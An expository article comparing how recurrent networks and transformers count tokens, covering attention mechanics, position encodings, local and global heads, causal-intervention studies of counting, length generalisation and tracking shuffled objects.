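# How transformers and recurrent networks compute differently, and how local and global attention heads divide the work of counting

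## How recurrent networks and transformers read a sequence

Recurrent networks and transformers are the two main families of neural network for processing sequences such as text, speech or program code. Both take in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or symbols) and usually learn by predicting the next one. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read, while a transformer keeps a separate record for every token so far and uses those records to make each prediction. Recurrent networks dominated language processing until they were displaced by transformers, introduced in 2017, largely because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

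Counting is a good task for comparing recurrent networks and transformers because both can learn it, but the obvious method for one is awkward for the other. A short example is the string a a b, preceded by a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS.

### The recurrent update

A recurrent network applies one rule over and over:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the token at step t, h(t) is the hidden state (a list of numbers of fixed length), and f is a learned function, the same at every step. A second function turns the new state into a prediction. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) emphasises that the hidden state is a bottleneck, because whatever the network retains of the past has to fit into h. The classic recurrent networks are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In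 both, f contains gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept and how much new information is added.

Suppose the task is to count the a's. A hand-built recurrent network needs only one number in its state. The number starts at 0, and f adds 1 for every a and leaves it unchanged for any other token. Over BOS, a, a, b, the state runs 0, 1, 2, 2. A number that the network stores and updates token by token like this is called a running count. Grant and colleagues found one in GRUs they had trained.

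State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a newer kind of recurrent network. Their update is linear in the previous state:

h(t+1) = A(t)h(t) + B(t)x(t)

In Mamba, the current token influences A(t) and B(t), so different tokens can preserve or overwrite different parts of the state. Training can run in parallel because two linear steps in a row amount to one linear step. The hardware can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover a thousand tokens in about ten rounds. The f of a GRU is nonlinear, so its steps don't merge this way. A state-space model still belongs with the recurrent networks because it carries a single fixed-size state forward when it generates text. It can also hold the same running count if A is 1 and B adds 1 for an a and 0 otherwise.

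### Attention

In a transformer every position has its own vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. An attention head is the component that lets one position draw on others. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. The head then compares the query at position n with the keys at all positions m up to n:

α(n, m) = exp(q(n)·k(m)/√d) / Σ exp(q(n)·k(i)/√d), summing over i = 1, …, n

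o(n) = Σ α(n, m) v(m), summing over m = 1, …, n

The number d is the length of a key. The first line is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output o(n) is a weighted average of values. A causal mask restricts the sums to positions up to n, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict. The attention output then goes through a feed-forward layer, a small network that works on each position separately.

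In uniform attention, a head's scores are all equal, so at the final b of BOS a a b it gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. If the value vector is (1, 0) for an a, (0, 1) for BOS and (0, 0) for b, the head's output is (2/4, 1/4). The head reads both a's directly, without an intermediate result at either one.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each layer computes all positions at the same time from the previous layer's output, so position 3 cannot use position 2's result from the same layer. Grant and colleagues point out that this limits how far a transformer can carry a running state. If the starting state is at the first position when the text enters the network, the second position can hold the first update after one layer, and the third can hold the second update after two. The state advances one step per attention layer, so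 a two-layer transformer can carry it two steps, while a single-layer GRU carries it through every token of the text.

The argument assumes that each state can be computed only from the one just before it. Counting doesn't require this, because additions can happen in any order and a head can gather all the tokens at once. A shallow transformer can therefore count by recomputing the total from the earlier tokens at each step, which Grant and colleagues call an anti-Markovian solution. Transformers can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate results, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, because the written tokens come back as input and serve as the running state.

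### Position encodings

Nothing in the product q·k depends on where the two tokens stand. Most transformers add that information through a position encoding. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compare the common schemes. Absolute encodings add a vector for position 1, 2, 3 and so on to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows in proportion to distance. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query at position t and a key at position i, the two rotations combine so that only the difference i − t remains in the score:

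(R(tθ)q)·(R(iθ)k) = q·R((i − t)θ)k

The last option is NoPE, which uses no position encoding. The model can still infer position because the causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. A head at position 5 averages over five tokens, and a head at position 50 averages over fifty. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that position can be recovered this way. In their proof, BOS has value 1 and every other token has value 0, so uniform attention at position t returns 1/t, which a wide enough feed-forward layer can convert into t.

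Absolute position also leaks into models that use RoPE, which in principle encodes only distance. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured traces of absolute position in the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The traces were strongest in the first five positions, where the causal mask accounted for 49 to 80 percent of them and the residual stream for the rest. They dropped about fourfold over the next few tokens. Experiments on counting therefore have to check that the model is counting rather than using absolute position.

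### Local and global heads

A global head can attend to every earlier position, while a local head can attend only to a few nearby ones. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) defines a local head by its mask, which lets a k-local head at position n attend only to positions n − k to n − 1. With k = 1, the head attends only to the preceding token.

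Global and local attention heads capture different information about a sequence. For example, a uniform global head at the final b computes the same proportion of a's for the strings a a b b and a b a b. A 1-local head at that position reads only the preceding symbol, which is b in the first string and a in the second, but its output doesn't show how many a's either string contains.

An attention head can be called "local" in at least two senses. It may have a window built into the architecture, which sets the weight on anything outside it to zero whatever the text. A head without a window can also learn to attend nearby, though on an unusual input its attention can go elsewhere. Heads that select by content, for instance by attending to an earlier occurrence of the current token, are easily mistaken for local ones. The match may be three tokens back or three thousand, but in a short text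 it can only be close. Induction, in which a model finds an earlier match and copies what followed it, depends on this kind of selection.

"Local head" and "global head" are exact terms for an architecture with built-in masks, but idealisations for most heads in a large trained model. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, directed their attention on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60 percent of all attention went to attention sinks, tokens that a head attends to by default. Of the remainder, a little over half fell on the current token or the 64 tokens before it, and about 18 percent on content words further back. Even with all the short distances pooled into one category, only 191 heads were almost purely local. Another 674 mixed near and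 far.

Researchers can sort learned attention heads by how local or global they are. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by the average distance of their attention and labels the top quarter global and the bottom quarter local. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Removing the global heads hurt performance more than removing the local ones, and the gap grew when the relevant evidence was further from the masked token. This suggests the labels reflect a real difference in what the heads do, although the one-quarter cutoff is arbitrary.

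BOS is often the sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS from the first position to a later one in Llama and Mistral, the sink moved with it. They also found that the positions with the most attention carried no decodable information about the topic of the text. So heavy attention on BOS doesn't show that a head is reading content there, although BOS can contribute to the computation when a model counts.

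### Counting with proportions

Attention weights add up to 1, so uniform attention gives the proportion of each token rather than its count. The proportion of `a` is 1/2 in both `a b` and `a a b b`, so later layers cannot tell from that proportion alone whether there was one `a` or two. Adding a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token makes the count recoverable. Each sequence has exactly one BOS, so its proportion equals the weight of a single token, and dividing the proportion of `a` by the proportion of BOS gives the number of `a`s.

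| Token just read | Running count in a recurrent state | Share of a | Share of BOS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

When b arrives, the share of a falls from 2/3 to 2/4, although the number of a's has not changed. The share of BOS falls by the same factor, so the ratio of the two shares stays at 2.

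Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, develop this into a general method for compiling counting programs into transformers. When the sequence starts with a BOS token, the residual stream stores a count C at position i as C/(i + 1). The network often doesn't need to undo the division. For example, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing the two fractions directly, because they have the same denominator.

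A head can also count by content, giving weight only to tokens that match the current one. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each letter occurs in a string of ten, with an alphabet of 32. In a model with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the weight that a letter's position placed on BOS varied with that letter's count, and the feed-forward layer read the count from this weight. One hidden neuron is enough in theory, and a trained model with two reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Softmax attention without BOS lacks this signal, and it came close to perfect accuracy only when the embedding and the feed-forward layer were both larger than the alphabet, so that the feed-forward layer could compare letters one by one. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse a matching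 head whose output shrinks as 1/count. They prove that a feed-forward layer must grow in proportion to the length of the text to invert this output accurately enough to tell counts apart.

In each case, the proportions get closer together as the string gets longer. If two strings have the same length N and one has one more a than the other, their shares of a differ by 1/N. If the extra a also makes the string longer, the difference can be much smaller. A run of n a's after BOS has a share of n/(n + 1), and one more a raises it by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 1/20 after three a's and about 1/10,300 after a hundred. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 18/19 and 19/20 already round to the same value. The share of BOS stays distinguishable for longer because floating-point formats space small numbers more finely, but within a few hundred tokens neighbouring values of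 1/n also round to the same value.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) observed the crowding in a full-sized model in *Transformers need glasses!*. They asked Gemma 7B how many ones a string contained, asked again after adding a 1 to the end, and compared the final-layer vectors from which the model predicts its answer. At around 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of machine precision. The vectors became this close only in longer strings when the digits varied instead of being all ones, and adding a comma after every third digit kept them apart in a copying task. The paper's theorem assumes that position information fades with distance, so it does not cover every transformer.

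In a running count, by contrast, 100 and 101 can be as far apart as 2 and 3. But small errors in each update of a recurrent network can build up over a long string.

### Testing on longer strings

These weaknesses show up in tests of length generalisation, which measure how well a network handles sequences longer than any in its training data. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. On parity, the task of deciding whether the number of a given symbol is odd or even, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM both scored 100 percent, while the best transformer scored 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Parity is hard to compute from averages because one symbol reverses the answer but barely changes the proportion. On bucket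 sort, which a network can solve by counting each symbol, the LSTM scored 99.3 percent and the transformer 91.9 percent. The plain recurrent network scored only 27.9 percent, so a fixed-size state does not guarantee that a network learns to count. These transformers processed the whole input at once, without a causal mask, so the scores do not apply directly to language models.

Position encodings also affect how well transformers handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers on problems up to length 20 and tested them up to length 40. Models with no position encoding ranked best overall across ten tasks, while RoPE and absolute encodings did poorly. One likely reason is that longer texts contain positions and distances that were absent from training.

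### Causal interventions

Failure on long strings gives evidence about a network's mechanism, but success doesn't identify the mechanism, because a network that stores a running count and one that recounts from scratch give the same answers. Grant and colleagues trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to above 99 percent accuracy before analysing any of them, so accuracy could not distinguish the networks. Mechanisms can also differ among transformers. In the letter-counting models of Behrens and colleagues, transformers with and without BOS reached high accuracy but divided the work differently between attention and the feed-forward layer.

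Researchers use causal interventions to find out which mechanism a network uses. They record an internal activation while the network runs on one input, then substitute it for the corresponding activation during a run on another input. For example, they might replace a recurrent network's hidden state after five a's with its state after two. If the state holds the count, the network should continue as if it had read two. In a transformer that recounts at every step, replacing the latest position's activation should change little, because the heads read the other tokens again.

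Usually a quantity such as a count is spread over many neurons, so the experimenter has to find the right combination to swap. Grant and colleagues use a method called distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation Q of the hidden state, exchanges some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

h(new) = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q h(target) + D Q h(source)]

The matrix D selects the coordinates to exchange. The score is the share of trials in which the network behaves exactly as the hypothesis predicts after the exchange.

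The same work shows why the swap is necessary. In an LSTM with 20 units, two neurons tracked the count closely and looked like the counter on a plot, but exchanging both produced the predicted behaviour in only 39.9 percent of trials. Interventions can also mislead if the search is flexible enough. When Grant and colleagues allowed general linear maps instead of rotations, the same GRUs matched two different counting programs with over 95 percent success. A successful swap shows that the information is present and that the network's behaviour depends on it, but it does not always identify a single algorithm.

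Two questions remain that the formulas alone can't answer. The first is whether recurrent networks and transformers trained on the same task compute differently, or whether smaller choices, such as a start token or an extra layer, matter as much as the architecture. The second is whether the roles of local and global heads explain how a transformer combines information about which tokens are adjacent and how many there are.

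## Producing as many tokens as were seen

Grant and colleagues made the most direct comparison of counting in recurrent networks and transformers. Their task is a version of one psychologists have used to test number skills in people whose language has no exact number words.

### The task and its variants

Each sequence starts with BOS, continues with between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (D), and then has a trigger token (T). The network must answer with the same number of response tokens (R) and finish with an end-of-sequence token, EOS. With two demonstration tokens, the full sequence is BOS D D T R R EOS. No token stands for a number, so only the number of D tokens indicates how many R tokens to produce. A trial is correct only if the network predicts every R and the EOS.

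In the Single-Object variant, all demonstration tokens are identical. The Multi-Object variant draws them at random from three types. The Same-Object variant uses one token, C, on both sides of the trigger T, so each C before T adds one to the number of tokens to produce, and each C after T reduces the number remaining by one.

A transformer could use arithmetic on positions instead of counting. If BOS is at position 0 and there are n items, the trigger token T is at position n + 1 and the last response is at 2n + 1. To remove this shortcut, Grant and colleagues made variable-length versions in which each demonstration-phase token has a 20 percent chance of being a "void" token that doesn't count, so the position of T no longer determines n.

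The training data left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. All four lie inside the trained range, so they test interpolation and don't show whether a network can count past 20.

Each recurrent network had a single GRU or LSTM cell, usually with a state of 128 numbers. The main transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and used either RoPE or no position encoding (NoPE). Grant and colleagues used a one-layer NoPE transformer for a simplified version of the task. They trained five networks per condition. On the Same-Object task, none of the NoPE transformers reached the 99 percent accuracy required for analysis.

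### Three programs that give the same answers

Grant and colleagues compared the networks with three short programs. The up-down program keeps a single count, which rises with each demonstration token (D) and falls with each response token (R), and a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The up-up program counts D and R tokens separately and stops when the counts are equal. The context-sum program stores no total. At every step, it assigns +1 to each earlier D and −1 to each earlier R and adds them up again.

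| Token just read | Up-down: count | Up-up: demonstrations, responses | Context-sum: values added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| D | 2 | 2, 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| T | 2 | 2, 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| R | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| R | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

All three programs output EOS after the second R, so only an intervention can tell them apart. Suppose a network has read D D D T R and has two responses left. The experimenter overwrites part of its state with the corresponding part from a run on D D D D T R R R, which has one response left. If that part holds the up-down count, the network should produce one more R and stop. If it holds a separate demonstration count, the network's state now records four demonstrations and one response, so it should produce three more. If it holds the response count, the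 state records three demonstrations and three responses, so the network should stop at once.

### What the recurrent networks stored

Grant and colleagues ran a separate distributed alignment search for each variable in each program, fitting the rotation on 10,000 pairs of sequences. The table gives, for the two kinds of recurrent network, the percentage of exchanges on new pairs that had the predicted effect.

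| Variable exchanged | GRU, Multi | GRU, Single | GRU, Same | LSTM, Multi | LSTM, Single | LSTM, Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count (up-down) | 94.6 | 90.8 | 37.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| Demonstrations (up-up) | 48.1 | 60.6 | 25.0 | 54.2 | 40.9 | 86.0 |
| Responses (up-up) | 41.7 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 53.7 | 43.9 | 80.1 |

In the Multi-Object and Single-Object tasks, the up-down program fits both kinds of network much better than the up-up program. Scores of 40 or 60 percent overstate the support for the up-up program, because the two programs often give the same predictions. Before the trigger, for example, the up-down count equals the demonstration count. The up-down program's better fit is good evidence that these networks store a running count and that their later output depends on it.

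The Same-Object GRUs solve the task just as well, but differently. Grant and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in one of them. In a Multi-Object GRU, the state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line. In the Same-Object GRU, it jumps back to the start of the parallel line and moves forward again, at a pace that depends on the number of items. The state seems to track progress towards a fixed endpoint, with larger steps when fewer responses are due. Grant and colleagues wrote a fourth program that works this way, but it predicted only 58.1 percent of exchanges.

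General linear maps fit both the up-down and the up-up program, so they don't show which one these GRUs run. A stricter test allowed the linear map to exchange only one coordinate. The count then transferred in 94.4 percent of trials for Multi-Object GRUs and 68 percent for Same-Object ones. Reusing one token for both phases changed how a GRU represented number, so even the finding of a simple running count depends on details of the task.

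The stored count is also graded. In a Multi-Object GRU, exchanges failed more often when the counts were large and when they were far apart, neither of which would happen in a program that stores an exact integer. People show similar effects when they compare numbers, but here the cause may be that small counts occur more often. A network passes through them on the way to every large count, and the sequences used to fit the rotation also contained more of them.

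Wider GRUs matched the up-down program more closely. During training, the match improved at about the same time as accuracy, which suggests that the networks did not first memorise separate answers and later replace them with a counter.

### Recomputation in small transformers

The one-layer transformer shows most simply how a network can solve the task without carrying a count. Its sequences had no BOS or trigger, so three items gave D D D R R R EOS. Without a position encoding, every D makes the same contribution to the attention head's output, wherever it stands, and so does every R. If the head attends uniformly and the values are +1 for D and −1 for R, its output after n demonstrations and r responses is

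o = (n − r)/(n + r)

For three items, the output is 2/4 after the first response, 1/5 after the second and 0/6 after the third. The network should produce EOS when the output reaches zero. Because it only has to distinguish zero from a positive number, it doesn't need BOS to undo the division. However, the gap between zero and the smallest positive output shrinks as n grows. One response before the end, the output is 1/(2n − 1), which is 1/5 for three items and 1/39 for twenty.

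Grant and colleagues tested this account by adding contributions inside the attention calculation. After D D D R, an extra R contribution changes the output from 2/4 to 1/5, exactly as if the network had already produced another response. An extra D contribution has the opposite effect. With these additions, they could shift the trained network's stopping point with 100 percent accuracy.

One experiment on the two-layer transformers replaced the first layer's entire output at the latest response with the output from another sequence. In a two-layer model, one position can pass a count to a later one only through the first layer's output, because the first attention layer is the first chance to gather information from other tokens and the second is the last chance to pass it on. If the latest position carried everything the model needed, the model should have continued as in the other sequence.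 Instead, the RoPE transformers trained on the Multi-Object task kept their original behaviour in 96.4 percent of trials, and the figure was 94.9 percent on the variable-length version.

The swap rules out a count that passes from each response to the next, but the transformer could still store an intermediate total somewhere else. For instance, the first layer could add up the demonstrations at the trigger (T), and the second layer could read that total from T at every response (R). Swapping the vector at an R would not change the total at T.

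A further test looked for the +1 and −1 of the context-sum program. Grant and colleagues searched the token embeddings for a part that held these values. Replacing the +1 of one D with the −1 of an R should lower the total by two and make the model stop two responses early. The RoPE transformers on the standard Multi-Object task behaved as predicted in 80.0 percent of trials, and the NoPE transformers in 88.2 percent. On the variable-length version, the RoPE figure rose to 93.5 percent. (One table in the paper puts that last figure under the Same-Object task, but the text and a chart both assign it to the variable-length one.)

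The rise suggests that RoPE transformers use position as a partial substitute for counting when the task allows it. The attention weights also suggest this, since response positions attend surprisingly little to earlier R tokens. Part of this shortcut still works even in the variable-length task, because void tokens occur only before the trigger, so the distance back to T still gives the number of responses so far.

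### Does a cumulative state need one layer per step?

Grant and colleagues also argue that a shallow transformer has no choice but to recompute. They define a cumulative state by the rule

s(i) = g(s(i − 1), x(i))

where x(i) is the token at position i and g is the update. Since such a state advances only one position per attention layer, they prove by induction that position t needs t layers. With twenty items, the last response is 41 positions after BOS, so a transformer that counted this way would need 41 layers.

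The induction is valid, but the theorem assumes that position i can hold s(i) only after i layers, which is nearly the conclusion. This assumption is false for counting, because the one-layer transformer computes (n − r)/(n + r) without first computing the same quantity at the previous position. Even when the order of the updates matters, a transformer can sometimes combine steps in parallel and need far fewer layers than steps.

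So the theorem shows that a shallow transformer cannot pass a state along the sequence one token at a time, but it doesn't rule out a count in the residual stream. The case for recomputation in these models therefore rests on the interventions. When Grant and colleagues tried to exchange an up-down count in the transformers, only 11 to 13 percent of trials followed the prediction, against 94.6 percent in the Multi-Object GRUs. But the transformers' score would be low even if each position contained a correct count, as long as later positions ignored it and gathered the tokens again.

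### Deeper models and written-out reasoning

A large language model has dozens of layers, so it can form partial counts in early layers that later positions can build on, and there is some evidence that this happens. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a list and examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They replaced the internal states of the last few items, from layer 8 upwards, with states from a list of a different length. The count from the other list carried forward, which is the opposite of what the swap did in the two-layer transformers.

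The two swaps differ in extent and timing as well as depth. Dai and Fan replaced several positions across many layers while the model was reading the items, whereas Grant and colleagues replaced one vector in one layer during the response. Still, the result is hard to explain if the model always recounts from the raw tokens. Small transformers show that recomputation is sufficient for the task and that training can produce it, but they can't show which method a deeper model will use.

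Deep models can also attend to many items at once when they have to answer immediately. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records in a long text and asked language models how many there were. They studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in detail, using texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the two models answered without written reasoning, certain heads in each spread their attention over most of the records at the point of answering. Switching off those heads changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count, compared with 4 percent for random heads in the same layers. In Gemma, the change was 24.7 percent, compared with 6 percent for random heads.

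The states at the records contained a rough running count. A linear readout could estimate how many records had appeared so far, but the states for neighbouring counts overlapped, and a classifier identified the exact count only 46 percent of the time in Qwen and 40 percent in Gemma. Shifting the state at the last record along the readout's direction didn't reliably raise or lower the answer. Both models form noisy counts along the way and then draw on many records at the end, which differs from both the GRU's clean counter and a plain sum over raw tokens.

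A transformer that writes out its reasoning can carry a state in the text. The number of layers then no longer limits the total number of steps, only the work done between one written token and the next. Grant and colleagues expect recurrent networks to gain less from writing out their reasoning because they already carry a state.

The reasoning models that Shan and colleagues studied wrote out the records one by one. Just before each item, the relevant heads attended mainly to the next record in the text. In Qwen, with ten records, the states at the written items identified the running count 98 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the states at the original records without reasoning. Interventions suggested that the models updated an internal counter as they wrote, even when they didn't number the items. Across 12 groups of models, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to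 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy on texts of 1,000 tokens fell from 100 percent for three records to 30 percent for ten and zero for twenty.

An error in any update can still make the carried state wrong. If each retrieval fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is (1 − γ)^N. A 2 percent failure rate would give about 82 percent accuracy for ten records and 67 percent for twenty. Shan and colleagues propose this as an approximate explanation of why reasoning models also do worse when many records are spread over a long text.

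The benefit also seems to depend on whether the model can tell the items apart. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in how far they could count identical items was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Some individual models gained or lost a lot. Dai and Fan argue that a written note such as "25 so far" doesn't help much if nothing in the list marks the twenty-fifth item. The records in the other study had different contents, so a model could match each written item to its source.

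### Counting beyond the trained range

A stored count should in principle extend to larger numbers, because the update is the same at every step. Whether it does so depends on how the network stores it. Before transformers took over language processing, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained why LSTMs should count further than GRUs. The relevant updates, for one number in each network's memory, are

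LSTM: c(t) = f·c(t − 1) + i·u(t)

GRU: h(t) = z·h(t − 1) + (1 − z)·u(t)

In both, u(t) is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, and f, i and z are gates. An LSTM can set f and i to 1 and add or subtract 1 at each step, so c can keep growing. These settings are fairly easy to learn and keep stable because they are at the gates' limits. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and u(t), so it stays between −1 and 1. The GRU has to fit all its counts into that interval, which requires precise intermediate gate settings.

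Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten hidden dimensions, to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, then began to accept strings with one b too many, because its steps up for each a and down for each b were not quite equal and the errors accumulated. The GRU accepted strings with one extra b once n passed 38, well within its training range. On random test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100 percent and the GRU 87 percent.

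These results are compatible with the running count in the GRUs that Grant and colleagues trained. Those GRUs had 128 dimensions and only had to count to 20, so a bounded state could be enough. The LSTMs in that study matched the up-down program more closely than the GRUs, as the two update rules would suggest, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) extended the comparison to transformers and state-space models. To count inductively is to learn what the numbers up to some limit refer to, then infer that one more item means the next number in the list. A fair test has to show the network the words for larger numbers without showing it that many items. Adding the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on to the training data taught transformers to recite it, but they still scored zero on larger counts.

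In the version that worked better, called shifted start, each sequence begins with a number, and the network must continue counting from it. If the number is 20, three a's should produce 21, 22 and 23. Chang and Bisk trained on sequences with up to 50 a's and tested on the 51st to the 100th. They also tested modular counting, where the output returns to 0 after 9, and selective counting, where the output at each token should be the number of times that type of token has occurred so far. In selective counting, the test sequences were longer than the training ones, but the counts stayed within the trained range.

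The table gives percent accuracy on the part of each sequence beyond the training length. All networks have four layers, and each figure is the best of five training runs. S4 is a state-space model that preceded Mamba, and RWKV is a recurrent network built around a decaying weighted average of the past.

| Network | Shifted start | Modular | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
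| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 |
| Mamba | 97.5 | 16.6 | 97.0 |
| RWKV | 93.8 | 12.8 | 100 |
| Transformer, NoPE | 46.1 | 11.8 | 100 |
| Transformer, learned absolute positions | 51.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, RoPE | 98.9 | 11.8 | 52.5 |

The LSTM did equally well with a single layer, whereas the best one-layer transformer reached only 50.5 percent on shifted start. The four-layer RoPE transformer succeeded on shifted start but failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Chang and Bisk know of no general method for a transformer to solve this version of the task.

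Transformers with NoPE or RoPE fail at modular counting when the input consists entirely of a's and has no BOS. A head that averages identical value vectors outputs that same vector however many there are, so a NoPE transformer cannot count the tokens. RoPE has the same problem because it changes the attention weights but not the values. Both models scored about 12 percent even on lengths seen in training. Adding BOS raised that to 100 percent, but on longer sequences the four-layer NoPE and RoPE models still reached only 8.6 and 41.6 percent.

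NoPE did very well on selective counting, where the tokens vary. Chang and Bisk propose that the transformer first identifies the opening token and then uses it in place of BOS to recover the count from proportions. RoPE makes this harder because its attention scores depend on distance as well as token type.

Some networks can represent a solution that extends to longer sequences but only sometimes learn it, so their best runs partly reflect luck. Mamba's median on shifted start was 51.7 percent, and the median for learned absolute positions was 26.6 percent. The LSTM reached 100 percent on all three tasks in its median run as well as its best.

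Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer recurrent networks count less well because their state updates are simpler, to allow training in parallel. The lack of a nonlinearity in those updates can't be the whole explanation, because S4's update is linear too, yet it handled modular counting perfectly where Mamba failed. S4 did worse than Mamba on selective counting, where the update has to depend on the token. Carrying a state forward gives a network a natural way to count, but the kinds of counting it can do depend on how it updates that state.

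## Tracking objects as they are shuffled

The order of moves matters in a shuffle, unlike the order of additions in a sum. If three objects start as A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. A uniform average over the moves would be the same in both cases. A transformer that updated the arrangement by one move per layer would soon run out of layers, so shuffling tests whether transformers have another way to track a changing arrangement.

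*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies the tracking of shuffled objects because many other problems reduce to it. With five or more objects, following a shuffle is as hard as simulating any finite-state machine or evaluating a Boolean expression.

### Eight moves in three rounds

In this example, L swaps the first two objects, R swaps the last two, and C moves the last object to the front. The table shows the sequence L C R C L R C R one move at a time.

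| | Start | L | C | R | C | L | R | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | ABC | BAC | CBA | CAB | BCA | CBA | CAB | BCA | BAC |
| L and R moves so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Applying eight moves one at a time takes eight updates, each of which needs the result of the one before. The alternative is to combine neighbouring moves before working out where any object is. Suppose three objects are in the order xyz. L swaps the first two, giving yxz, and C then moves the last to the front, giving zyx, so a single move that reverses the order can replace the pair. Combining the other three pairs in the same way leaves four moves, which combine into two and then into one.

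| Round | Combined moves and their effect on xyz |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 1–2: zyx; 3–4: yxz; 5–6: yzx; 7–8: zyx |
| Fours | 1–4: yzx; 5–8: xzy |
| Eight | 1–8: yxz |

The last line turns ABC into BAC, as before. The method works because composing moves is associative, which means the moves must stay in order but can be grouped in any way. Each round doubles the number of moves covered, so n moves take about log₂ n rounds. Eight moves take three rounds, and a hundred take seven.

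The intermediate results differ from those of a recurrent network. The entry for moves 5–8 records that the last two objects change places but not which objects they are, so it describes a change that could apply to any arrangement.

A transformer can do one round per layer. Let P(t, l) be the combined effect of the last 2^l moves up to position t, or of all the moves so far if there are fewer. Then

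P(t, l) = P(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) followed by P(t, l − 1)

At position 8, the first layer needs a head that attends one position back, the second two back, and the third four back. The model starts with local spans and widens them until they cover the whole sequence. The same calculation runs at every position, so the model also gets the arrangement after each earlier move.

With three objects, a transformer can also use a shortcut whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the shuffle. Any rearrangement of three objects is a rotation by zero, one or two places, with or without a swap. Two counts are enough to track them: the number of swaps modulo 2, and the total rotation modulo 3, with each rotation counted forwards or backwards depending on whether the number of earlier swaps is even or odd. Rearrangements of five objects don't break down into counts like this. A transformer of fixed depth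 can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which roughly contains the problems that a fixed number of highly parallel steps can solve at any length. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that the two classes differ. If they do, longer shuffles of five objects need deeper transformers.

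### What trained transformers do

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves for three objects and another million for five. They trained transformers to give the arrangement after every move. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, and others used different sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, some pretrained and some not.

They compared the trained models with four candidate algorithms: one move per layer, a fixed-depth shortcut, the associative algorithm described above, and a variant they call the parity-associative algorithm. Unlike the associative algorithm, which builds a global result from local ones, the variant starts with a global count modulo two, which shows whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. In the example, L and R are odd moves and C is even, because it equals two swaps. The five odd moves make the total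 odd, which leaves only BAC, CBA and ACB as possible answers. With five objects, parity narrows 120 arrangements to 60. The model then composes moves in widening spans to find the rest of the answer.

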